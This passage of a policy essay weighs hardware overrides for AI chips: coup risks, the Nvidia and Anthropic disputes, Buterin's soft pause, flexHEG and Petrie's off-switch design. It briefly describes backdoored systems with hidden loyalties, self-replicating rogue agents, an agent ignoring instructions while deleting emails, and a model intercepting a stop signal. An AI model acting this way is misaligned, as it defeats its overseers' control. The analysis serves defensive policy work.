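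Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why such an imbalance could be dangerous in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak the plan or stay at home. If AI systems become able to do the work of those people, a very small group could seize power without them.

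The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders of a government or an army could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few senior people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use the systems' superhuman skill at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to gather enough power to take over.

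A general halt with exemptions would create the third situation, because the group wouldn't need better agents than everyone else if it could turn everyone else's off. Newspapers, opposition parties, courts and city governments could lose any agents they used to organise or to defend their networks. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced systems among several parties and buying AI for critical government work from independent suppliers. An override in nearly every accelerator could undo both precautions, because competing models often run on the same make of chip.

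How much a general halt would help a coup depends on how much the coup's opponents rely on agents. Today they could still phone one another, protest in the streets and publish on websites that don't need accelerators, so a halt would only be a nuisance. The argument applies to a society where agents do most of the administrative and security work and people have lost the habit of doing it themselves.

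Supporters can also argue that the switch could stop a coup that relied on thousands of agents, because an authoriser independent of the plotters could halt them. That independence is hard to guarantee when the plotters are already in government, since they would have a strong reason to take over the authoriser's office first. They would also be the people most likely to control exempt chips.

### A switch in someone else's hands

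Governments and companies already react strongly to the possibility that someone else could turn off their machines. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator met with Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, an AI accelerator designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

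Nvidia denied the allegation within days. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published the reply in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, and used it to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips.

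In NVIDIA's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber maintains that the company's chips do not have kill switches and should not. He points out that the same chips are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. A built-in way to disable them, he argues, would be a single point of failure for hackers to attack. He compares the idea to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

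Reber also answers people who point to the remote-wipe feature on smartphones. That feature is optional and the phone's owner controls it, whereas a switch in the chip would be permanent and outside the owner's control.

The statement's criticism of secret backdoors and controls that work without the user's knowledge doesn't apply to every override, since a legislator could require one openly and have it disclosed to buyers. The parking-brake comparison still applies, because the buyer in it could know about the remote control. The company also had a strong commercial motive to reassure Chinese customers. That doesn't make its security argument wrong, but it makes the statement better evidence of what customers fear than of what is technically unwise.

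Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Reber stresses that its flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with it. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption but block the government's access. The main danger of an override with a similar flaw would be that the owners it was meant to stop could get around it.

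A Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over a merely suspected override, so a confirmed one under American control would give other governments a strong reason to buy or build chips without it. A halt would not work on those chips.

The US government expressed a similar fear about Anthropic, warning in its memorandum of 2 March that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It also argued in court that the armed forces could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety, in the words of Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

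Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that once the military has deployed a Claude model, the company can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, two to one, in a case about a second designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform national-security work. The majority didn't need to find that a kill switch existed, because Anthropic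 trains every new version and the department could not keep using an old one forever. An owner who has to wait for the next licence in a default-off design depends on the authoriser in a similar way.

The majority also accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that they made no difference. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains their reasoning. The law defines a supply chain risk partly by whether someone could "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The judges read "manipulate" to mean only skilfully controlling something, and "deny" to mean only declining to allow something, so neither requires a bad motive. This resembles Pettit's view of the kindly master, although the judges based it on the wording of a procurement law, not on a theory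 of freedom.

Judge Henderson thought that the law was aimed at saboteurs and that the majority had stretched it to cover a company openly enforcing its contract. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

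If the ruling stands, a chip would be an even clearer supply chain risk than Claude if an outside authoriser could refuse to renew its licence. The department would presumably insist on exempt chips or on holding the switch itself. Like China, it was objecting to a power that someone else held over it, which is not evidence that either government would decline such a power over others.

The ruling also suggests how a court might review an emergency halt. The majority held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to exclude Anthropic first and hear its response afterwards. It also defended Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude. An official who ordered a general halt because a targeted one would take too long could use the same reasoning. The ruling came nearly seven months after the designation, and a business halted for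 that long could have closed.

### The "internet kill switch" and the right to compute

American legislators have argued over a similar power before. In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480, which would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics called this an internet kill switch. *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2011) reports that an earlier bill, S. 773, had already lost its kill-switch clause because the clause was so unpopular.

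The sponsors' committee, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, responded on 23 June with a press release, *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). The committee argued that the president already had broad emergency authority under the Communications Act of 1934 and that the bill would make its use less likely. The Act lets a president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Claburn's *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch* (2010) reports that Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, agreed, telling journalists that the bill contained no kill switch but that existing law already provided one.

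Civil-liberties groups worried less about whether the power was new than about its limits. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil Liberties Issues in Cybersecurity Bill* (2010), they asked for changes to protect free speech and privacy. The committee still approved the bill unanimously on 24 June. Free Press (2011), a media-policy campaign group, later complained that the bill defined an emergency vaguely and gave the government almost unchecked authority over key parts of the internet.

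The sponsors introduced a revised bill in February 2011, but by then Egypt's government had cut off its citizens' internet access during mass protests. *Updated cybersecurity bill draws continued criticism* (Moscaritolo, 2011) describes critics who feared that even the new version would give an American president a similar power. Congress passed neither bill. Public opposition blocked a new emergency power but left the 1934 law in place, so both sides could say that events had proved them right.

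Montana has since passed a Right to Compute Act, which protects people's ability to own and use computing equipment for lawful purposes. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions that infringe on the rights to property and free expression must be demonstrably necessary and "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights.

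The state could probably show a compelling interest in stopping a dangerous agent. A targeted halt might then pass the test, especially since the act protects only lawful uses. A general halt would be much less likely to pass, because nearly everyone it stopped would be using their computer lawfully. A law requiring every new chip to carry an override falls somewhere between the two, and whether it passes might depend on whether judges regard the standing power itself as a restriction or only its use.

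The act is a weak barrier in other ways. A state law can't prevent Congress from requiring an override nationwide. The act also limits only government actions, so it wouldn't apply to a chip maker that added an override voluntarily.

An earlier version of the bill shows that its supporters didn't object to every off switch. The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* would have required anyone who used AI to run critical infrastructure to be able to disable it. The final act, which appears in the Montana Code Annotated as *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk-management policy. Both versions put the responsibility on the organisation running the system. A legislator can therefore consistently demand that a power company be able to shut off its own AI while opposing a government switch for everyone else's.

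### The reply that this power already exists

Supporters of an override answer, much as Paller did in 2010, that the objectors don't have the independence they are defending. AI accelerators depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its parts. Makers sign their firmware with a secret key, and modern accelerators reject firmware without a valid signature. Whoever holds the key could sign a version that stops the chip from computing.

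Nvidia has already used its control over software to restrict what customers do with their chips. In 2021 it sold graphics cards designed to slow down when they detected a common form of cryptocurrency mining. A check between the chip, its firmware and the driver software enforced the limit, but Nvidia soon accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model. This makes Nvidia's later comparison with a parking brake seem a little selective, though the company announced the restriction before the cards went on sale and could not use it to stop a particular owner's machine remotely.

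Police with a warrant can seize a computer, and a government can order an electricity company to disconnect a building. Supporters therefore see the override as a more precise form of a power that citizens already live under. Halting one chip does less harm than cutting off a family's heating, and it avoids the risks of an armed raid.

Opponents reply that an override would be faster and cheaper than these methods, would work remotely and could reach everyone at once. The firmware key normally has no effect until an owner installs an update, so it can't reach someone who never updates. A raid requires sending officers to a specific location. If each raid costs $5,000 in staff time, for illustration, seizing 10,000 computers in separate raids would cost $50 million and take months. Once an override is in place, halting each additional computer would cost almost nothing.

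To seize 10,000 computers, a government needs judges to sign warrants and officers to carry them out, and any of them may object or talk to a reporter. This need for cooperation protects people. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could remove the same need from a coup. A general halt could require only a few people with the right keys, or a single person in a badly designed system.

The comparison with electricity is more difficult for opponents. Where homes have smart meters, a supplier can often disconnect them remotely, one at a time or in large numbers. A government that controlled the suppliers would already have something close to a general halt within its own borders. Cutting the power would be conspicuous, though, because it would also turn off lights and refrigerators, and an owner with a generator could keep computing. An override causes less incidental damage, which makes it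 easier to justify but also easier for an official to use on a thin excuse.

The supporters' reply is weakest when the computer is in another country. American police can't raid a flat in Munich, and the US government can't order a German electricity company to disconnect it. But an override in chips designed in California could stop a computer in that flat without the consent of any German court.

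## Proposals to limit who can use the switch and how

Some people would accept a switch that nobody can use alone or aim at a chosen owner. If several international bodies had to agree to use it, a chip owner in Kenya or Munich would not depend on a single office in Washington. If the switch could only stop every chip or none, an official could not use it to bully one importer. These restrictions would resolve much of the concern about a standing switch, but they would also limit which emergencies it could stop.

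### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed one such design in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025, originally titled "d/acc: one year later"). He described it as a "soft pause" for industrial AI hardware. A trusted chip in each machine would let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

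The same signatures would work on every machine, so an authoriser could not license only a friendly army's machines. Anyone who obtained a copy of the signatures could use them too. The authoriser might still pass the signatures to its friends in secret. To prevent that, Buterin suggests that the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone could see them.

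Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits that could check licences inside the chip, using random numbers to reject old licences. If each chip generates its own number, however, each licence works on only one chip, so the authoriser can refuse to license a particular owner's chips. Buterin's shared signatures would need another protection against reuse, such as a clock in the chip.

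Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, for example if an AI close to superintelligence (far beyond human ability) began to do serious harm. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* reports his argument that a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a century of complacent work. He would first try liability rules, which make people pay for the harm their AI causes. The cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist quotes him as saying he would turn to the pause if he became convinced that something more "muscular" was necessary.

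Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting construction of large AI data centres. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), Buterin replied that preparing the ability to make such a cut at a critical moment would be more effective. He again wanted to treat very large clusters of chips differently from consumer hardware.

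Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws. He thinks exemptions would be harder to arrange in hardware. When a critic said the pause was naive without military enforcement, Buterin answered that countries would make the key decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that later changed its mind would have to manufacture new hardware, which would take months, Coinlive reports.

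That answer covers a government that backs out late, but a government could also set aside unmodified chips years in advance. Preventing this would require inspectors in chip factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. They calculate that this would expose a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. Testing would not expose a secret factory, so they also suggest registering factories and their equipment, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for violations.

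### How many signatures a chip should need

In a default-off design, where chips run only while they have signed permission, requiring more signatures makes the chips easier to stop. Buterin's machines need signatures from all three bodies to run, so any one body can halt every machine by withholding its signature. His scheme does prevent anyone from stopping only the machines they choose.

In general, if chips need *k* signatures out of *n* to run, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to halt them. Suppose that in some political crisis, with no dangerous AI involved, each of three bodies independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance of a halt under each rule is then:

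- **All three signatures needed:** one refusal is enough, so the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.
- **Any two needed:** at least two bodies must refuse, so the chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%.
- **Any one needed:** all three must refuse, so the chance is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

In a real emergency the bodies should refuse, but the rule that best prevents unwanted halts is then the most likely to prevent a necessary one. Suppose each body independently has a 90% chance of refusing.

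| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to halt | Chance of an unwanted halt | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | One | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two | Two | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| Any one | Three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

On these figures, moving from three signatures to two makes an unwanted halt about twenty times less likely and lowers the chance of a necessary halt by less than three percentage points. Someone who fears superintelligence above everything else might still prefer Buterin's rule. Only the rule in the last row requires everyone's agreement for a halt. Aarne and Petrie suggest such a rule for operating licences, so that a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. However, a single state, or a thief with a single stolen key, could then keep every chip running through a real emergency.

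An off signal reverses all of this, because requiring more signatures on the stop order makes a halt harder.

Weekly renewal also gives each body 52 chances a year to fail by accident, through a strike, a lost key or a broken computer. If each signature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of not arriving, the probability of at least one accidental halt in a year would be 14% under the rule that needs all three signatures and about 1 in 6,400 under the rule that needs any two. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental halts under either rule, but it would delay a deliberate halt equally long.

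The weakest point of these calculations is their assumption that the bodies fail independently. Buterin makes a similar calculation in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), a post about security councils, which are groups of key-holders who can intervene when the software of a network built on Ethereum fails. He gives each of eight members a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that six or more members fail together, and can force a wrong result, is only 0.002%. Coinlive explains that this simple model counts refusing to sign as a failure, just like signing the wrong thing. Buterin warns that real members might collude, or that someone might coerce or hack them all in the same way.

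If the three bodies always refused together, every rule would produce an unwanted halt 5% of the time. That is less often than in the simple calculation for the rule that needs all three signatures, but seven times as often for the rule that needs any two. The truth is probably in between. Suppose a shared cause, such as pressure from one powerful government, makes all three refuse 2% of the time, and separate causes bring each body's total to 5%. The rule that needs any two signatures then halts the chips 2.3% of the time, about three times as often as in the simple calculation.

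Who the bodies are therefore matters as much as how many there are. Three agencies that rely on the same government for funding, or keep their keys in the same kind of device, provide much less protection than three that don't. Choosing rivals makes a joint refusal less likely but a single refusal more likely, and under Buterin's rule a single refusal stops everything.

### Rules that several states agree on

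Some of these problems disappear if the chips keep running by default and states only have to agree on changes to the rules. This is part of a proposal called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything going in and out of the chip and could block computations that broke a set of rules. The power to write the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between.

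In the design that Aarne and Petrie consider simplest, every major state or bloc in the agreement must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, and the chips lock if nothing replaces it. If the states can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one. A single state can therefore block new restrictions, but it can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

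With only three members, two could still collude to coerce the third. A state might also publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that special signing devices could number everything they sign, which would make a secret second signature impossible or at least detectable. They leave the details to later research.

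They also consider deliberately giving each bloc a veto over much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly, but countries that were falling behind could use the threat of it to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. As with importers, the threat could make governments comply without a shutdown. Such a threat is easier to defend between powers that can each threaten the other than between an office and a citizen, but citizens' chips would stop too if a government carried it out.

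Rules that apply to everyone are harder to abuse than licences that an official can refuse to one person, but they are a poor way to stop a rogue agent. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a chip cannot determine whether an agent searching for software flaws intends to repair or exploit them. Someone outside the chip has to decide which agent is dangerous, and that person has the discretion that the rules were supposed to remove.

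The proposal includes one strong protection for owners, a baseline of permitted computing that no authority could take away. If a licence or a set of rules expired, the chip would still run small computations and anything that certain authorities had permanently approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The importer from the domination argument could probably keep running her agent, since it needs little computing power, but a malicious owner could probably keep running a small agent too. Petrie and colleagues accept this risk because they think criminals will always be able to get small amounts of unrestricted computing power. The baseline would also be hard to build, and regulators could not reliably fix a loophole in it later.

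### Slowing the chips and ending the halt

The switch would do less damage if it slowed the chips down instead of stopping them, as Nvidia's graphics cards did when they detected cryptocurrency mining. A laboratory might accept a simulation that took ten days instead of one, but air-traffic controllers could not wait for delayed radar data.

Slowing the chips would also leave the agent running, though the delay would give defenders hours at a time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's experiments. If all of that time had been computation, a tenfold slowdown would have stretched it to between 5 and 10 hours. The real delay would be shorter, because slower chips would not lengthen the time spent moving the weights between machines, and an attacker with more chips could make up some of the lost speed.

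Another way to limit the damage is to make every halt temporary. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes a working example in the Superchain, a group of networks built on Ethereum. The Superchain's central pause ends automatically, so whoever orders it cannot keep the networks frozen by doing nothing.

A default-off chip can't easily have a halt that ends automatically after 30 days. If the chip restarted after 30 days without a licence, a malicious owner could disconnect it, wait 30 days and run whatever they liked. If it stayed off until someone signed a licence, the halt would last as long as the authorisers wanted. A law could order them to start signing again after 30 days unless a court extended the halt, but owners would still depend on the authorisers to obey. Legislators could reduce that dependence by requiring the authorisers to sign the restart licence when they begin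 the halt and leave it with a court, which could publish the licence on day 30 without asking them.

A law that created the override could also expire, but the mechanism would remain in every chip already sold. A final licence with no end date would release those chips from the override. Aarne and Petrie discuss a related "ratchet", under which rules can become looser but never stricter. This would reassure owners but stop regulators from tightening the rules in response to new evidence of danger.

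### Warrants and public logs

The most familiar protection for a targeted halt is a court warrant. An official would have to show a judge evidence against a particular owner, as the police do before they seize a computer. Halting only that owner's chips would require licences that differ from chip to chip, which Buterin's scheme deliberately excludes. Legislators would have to choose between a switch that can't single anyone out and one that can with a judge's approval.

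Engineers could build the warrant requirement into an off signal by making the chip ignore any stop order without a court's signature. This doesn't work in a default-off design, because an official stops the chip by not signing, which leaves no order for the court to check. The court would need its own key to license the chip if an official refused without good reason. That amounts to Aarne and Petrie's rule that any one signature is enough, with a court among the signers. A German court with such a key could protect the owner of the computer in Munich, if the US government were willing to let a foreign court overrule it.

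Public logs could help people notice abuse that no court had reviewed. Petrie and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove which licences they have issued and which they haven't. An authority can prove that it issued a licence by producing it, but proving that a licence does not exist is technically harder. To find out whether an office was punishing its critics, a journalist would need a list of every refusal, with the reason for each. The list would also reveal who was under investigation, so the office would probably publish it only after a delay.

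Under Buterin's scheme the log would be very simple, with one set of signatures each week, and everyone would notice a missing set. But a threat that had worked would not appear in any log, because the only entry would be a licence renewed on time.

### A stop that the owner holds

The least controversial remote stop is one that only the owner can use. Summer Yue could have used her phone to stop the agent that was deleting her emails if its model had been running on a chip with such a control. The command would go directly to the chip, so it would work even if the agent ignored its instructions or had taken over the rest of the computer. Nobody else would gain power over her, so the domination objection would not apply. An internet-connected power socket already does much the same thing, although cutting the power suddenly can damage files.

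A switch that the owner controls helps careless owners only if they realise that something is wrong. Owners whose machines a worm had hijacked could also use it once someone warned them. An owner could instead set the chip to stop unless they confirmed once a day that everything was fine. That would stop an agent left running while its owner was in hospital, but an owner who confirmed out of habit would keep a rogue agent running.

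Owners could also give up some control voluntarily. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments that an owner makes for a fixed period and can't revoke. A small business might let a security company stop its chip, perhaps in return for cheaper insurance.

None of this would stop a malicious owner, who would never press the button or sign such a commitment.

### The computers that a soft pause leaves running

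Buterin's all-or-nothing switch is the hardest of these designs to use against a particular person, but it can't reach an agent on a home computer. He aims to cover only 90 to 99% of computing power, so that nobody has to put shutdown chips in laptops or force small countries to take part. The switch therefore wouldn't cover an agent running on a gaming card.

The pause could even help a rogue agent running on a home computer. The agent would lose no computing power, while the businesses it was attacking could lose any AI defences they ran in data centres. Buterin argues that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 would give people a better chance against a runaway superintelligence, which he expects to depend on large amounts of it.

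Putting the same switch in home computers would extend its reach, but the authorisers would have to stop every computer to stop one. Buterin designed the pause for an emergency large enough to justify stopping the world's data centres. An attack by one self-hosted agent, such as a single data theft, would rarely be that large, so the authorisers would be unlikely to use the switch against it.

Aarne and Petrie would also exempt consumer graphics cards. They reason that criminals could use such cards only for small jobs, and would have no powerful model to run on them if flexHEG hardware kept the weights encrypted. The second assumption fails for models with open weights. Aarne and Petrie admit that even small amounts of computing power might turn out to be a serious threat, but they doubt that restrictions on new consumer cards would help, because nobody could realistically recall the cards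 people already own. They conclude that in that case the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies.

### Whether the industrial limit would last

Buterin expects the nuisance of getting weekly signatures to keep the scheme out of people's homes. This is not very convincing, because most home computers are already online and install updates without their owners doing anything, and a licence could arrive the same way. Weekly renewal would be a much greater nuisance for people who keep their machines offline, but there are too few of them to block a law.

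He also concedes that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he calls the pause a temporary measure that buys time for better defences. Opponents can use the same estimate to argue that a switch limited to industrial hardware will either become useless or spread to laptops.

The argument resumed in 2026 over a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. The plan, called "Plan A", comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would know where all the chips were, so neither could cheat. The plan leaves home computers alone at first, but if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might need to cap it with tradable permits or have chips redesigned to make them useless for training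 AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against people who called it Orwellian.

Some commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten were not reassured. One who runs old server hardware at home would accept restrictions only on machines too powerful for a household, and only if the threshold rose as technology improved. Another predicted that chip makers would design products just below any threshold, that AI developers would buy them, and that regulators would respond with a much broader rule. Defenders of the plan replied that specialised AI chips are easy to tell apart from gaming cards. One estimated that training on gaming cards costs roughly ten times as much, so regulators could leave a wide margin between the two.

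American export controls offer some evidence for both sides. The United States tightened its definition of restricted AI chips in October 2023, and Aarne and Petrie believe the new definition covered the right chips, because buyers who had been using legal workarounds turned to smuggling. This suggests that a workable threshold is possible, but the government had to revise its rule to get there, which supports the concern that a threshold can leave legal gaps.

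Home computers have some protection from restrictions for now, because a restriction that missed the cards people already own would achieve little. That protection will weaken as the cards wear out. Even Aarne and Petrie, who favour an exemption, mention a small tax on general-purpose consumer chips. The tax would encourage makers to sell devices more like games consoles, on which people can't easily run software they choose.

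Much of this dispute is about training powerful models, which takes far more computing power than running them. As long as the largest training runs need a data centre, a government that wants to control only those runs can leave home computers alone. Palisade's researchers expect capable open-weight models to fit on high-end consumer cards. If they are right, a switch meant to stop self-hosted agents would have to be in home computers from the start, and it would have to be able to stop one computer without stopping the rest.

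## Would a chip halt reach the agent in time?

An override for home computers has to work inside a chip whose owner may want to defeat it, and it has to take effect before the agent finishes its attack or moves to another machine. The most detailed public default-off design is the embedded off-switch that Petrie published in 2025.

### How the off-switch works

Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI accelerator. Each block goes through the same cycle independently of the others:

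1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which is good for one use only.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner's computer sends them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a secret key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. This key can verify a signature but can't produce one. A licence for an earlier nonce fails the check, so the owner can't reuse it.
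5. The block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
6. Every operation that the block controls uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops those operations.

Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding two numbers or routing data left or right. If even a few blocks stop, the chip produces wrong results. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working parts beside them.

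A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would take up to 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 would barely be enough once engineers add protection against people who measure or disturb the circuit from outside. Blocks ten times the size would take 5% of the chip, which a manufacturer would notice.

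An off signal can't reliably reach a shielded or disconnected chip, so Petrie's design keeps the chip off by default. Petrie was thinking mainly of stolen and smuggled chips in hidden data centres. A rogue agent that attacks strangers must stay online, but its owner can let the agent's traffic through and block the stop order.

Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, for instance by a secret billion-dollar project. Physical attacks on a chip are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, which is good protection against someone who needs thousands of chips but weaker protection against someone who needs only one. Ansari would settle for hardware that makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and that leaves evidence when a state tampers with it. That evidence helps an inspector enforce a treaty, but it doesn't stop an agent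 that is already running.

### A firmware version, and how ready either one is

A cheaper version, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), puts the licence check in the firmware, so it needs no new circuits. Each licence is for one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows a million billion cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 gigahertz.

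Petrie estimated that this version could be ready within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. An update could also add it to chips that people already own, and public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features it requires. But it is more exposed to physical attack because it depends on a few components instead of thousands of blocks. The owner also has to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, which might persuade a careless owner to install it but not a malicious one.

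Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Off-switches built into chips fall under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement gets the same technical rating, but Ansari calls it politically speculative because many states would refuse to let another country control the switch. Schemes that require several parties to sign before a large training run starts are also speculative. Nobody has manufactured Petrie's embedded off-switch or tested it against physical attack.

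Some of the parts already exist. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). But those customers want the licence to work, while an override has to work even against an owner who wants it to fail. Ansari advises legislators to fund the research and not to write laws that assume the devices are available.

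### How long a refusal takes

The circuitry can act almost instantly. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated controls that slow an A100 accelerator by restricting its memory system. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. In a default-off design, the delay arises because the chip keeps running until its current licence expires.

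Suppose each licence lasts for a period *T*, and chips' renewal times are spread evenly across that period. When the authoriser decides not to renew a chip's licence, that licence has *T*/2 left on average and *T* at most. The table compares these delays with the growth of an illustrative agent that starts as one copy and doubles every hour.

| Licence period | Average delay | Longest delay | Copies after the average delay | Copies after the longest delay |
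|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | More than there are computers | More than there are computers |

Petrie assumes two licences a day in one calculation, but elsewhere suggests that licences last for days, so that owners have time to repair a broken connection. Buterin's soft pause uses weekly signatures.

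The average delay is also a poor guide to the average damage. With daily licences, half of all refusals would take effect by the time there were 4,096 copies, but the slow cases are so much worse that the mean is about a million copies.

Hourly doubling is much faster than anything researchers have measured. In Air and colleagues' self-replication chain, a new copy appeared about every 54 minutes, but each copy made only one more, so growth was linear. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its network, which is roughly one doubling every 30 hours. At that pace, the number of copies would grow by only about a third during a 12-hour delay. Daily licences might therefore be quick enough for the agents of 2026 but far too slow for an agent that doubled every hour.

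Shorter licences reduce the delay but make the system more fragile. With hourly licences, an hour-long outage at the authoriser's office would stop every chip. Shorter licences also require more signatures. At Petrie's rate of two licences a day, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Hourly licences would need 12 times as many. Computers could manage that, but only by signing automatically with keys that are always online, where thieves can try to reach them.

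Engineers could combine the two forms of override, so that the chip obeys an off signal if one arrives and stops at expiry if none does. The signal could stop a careless owner's machine within seconds, and often a hijacked one too, since those machines are online and their owners have no reason to block the signal. Ma and Forzani warn that an AI model might try to intercept or block an outside trigger, as a human attacker might. If it succeeded, the chip would still stop at expiry.

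### Can an owner save up allowance?

In both of Petrie's designs, a licence runs out after a fixed amount of work, not after a fixed time as the figures in the table assume. An agent can spend much of its day waiting for websites and other programs to respond, so a licence could last longer than those figures suggest. A licence for one day at full speed would last ten days on a chip that was busy a tenth of the time.

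An owner could exploit this by requesting a full day's allowance every day and using only a tenth of it. After 30 days, the chip would hold enough allowance for 27 days of full-speed work. If the authoriser then refused to renew it, the owner could continue at the same pace for another 270 days.

Petrie's 2025 design has one safeguard against hoarding: a block loses its whole allowance when the power goes off. An electricity company could clear a hoard by interrupting the supply for a second, unless the owner had a battery. But honest owners would also lose their allowances in a blackout. A hospital would then have to contact the authoriser before its accelerators would work again.

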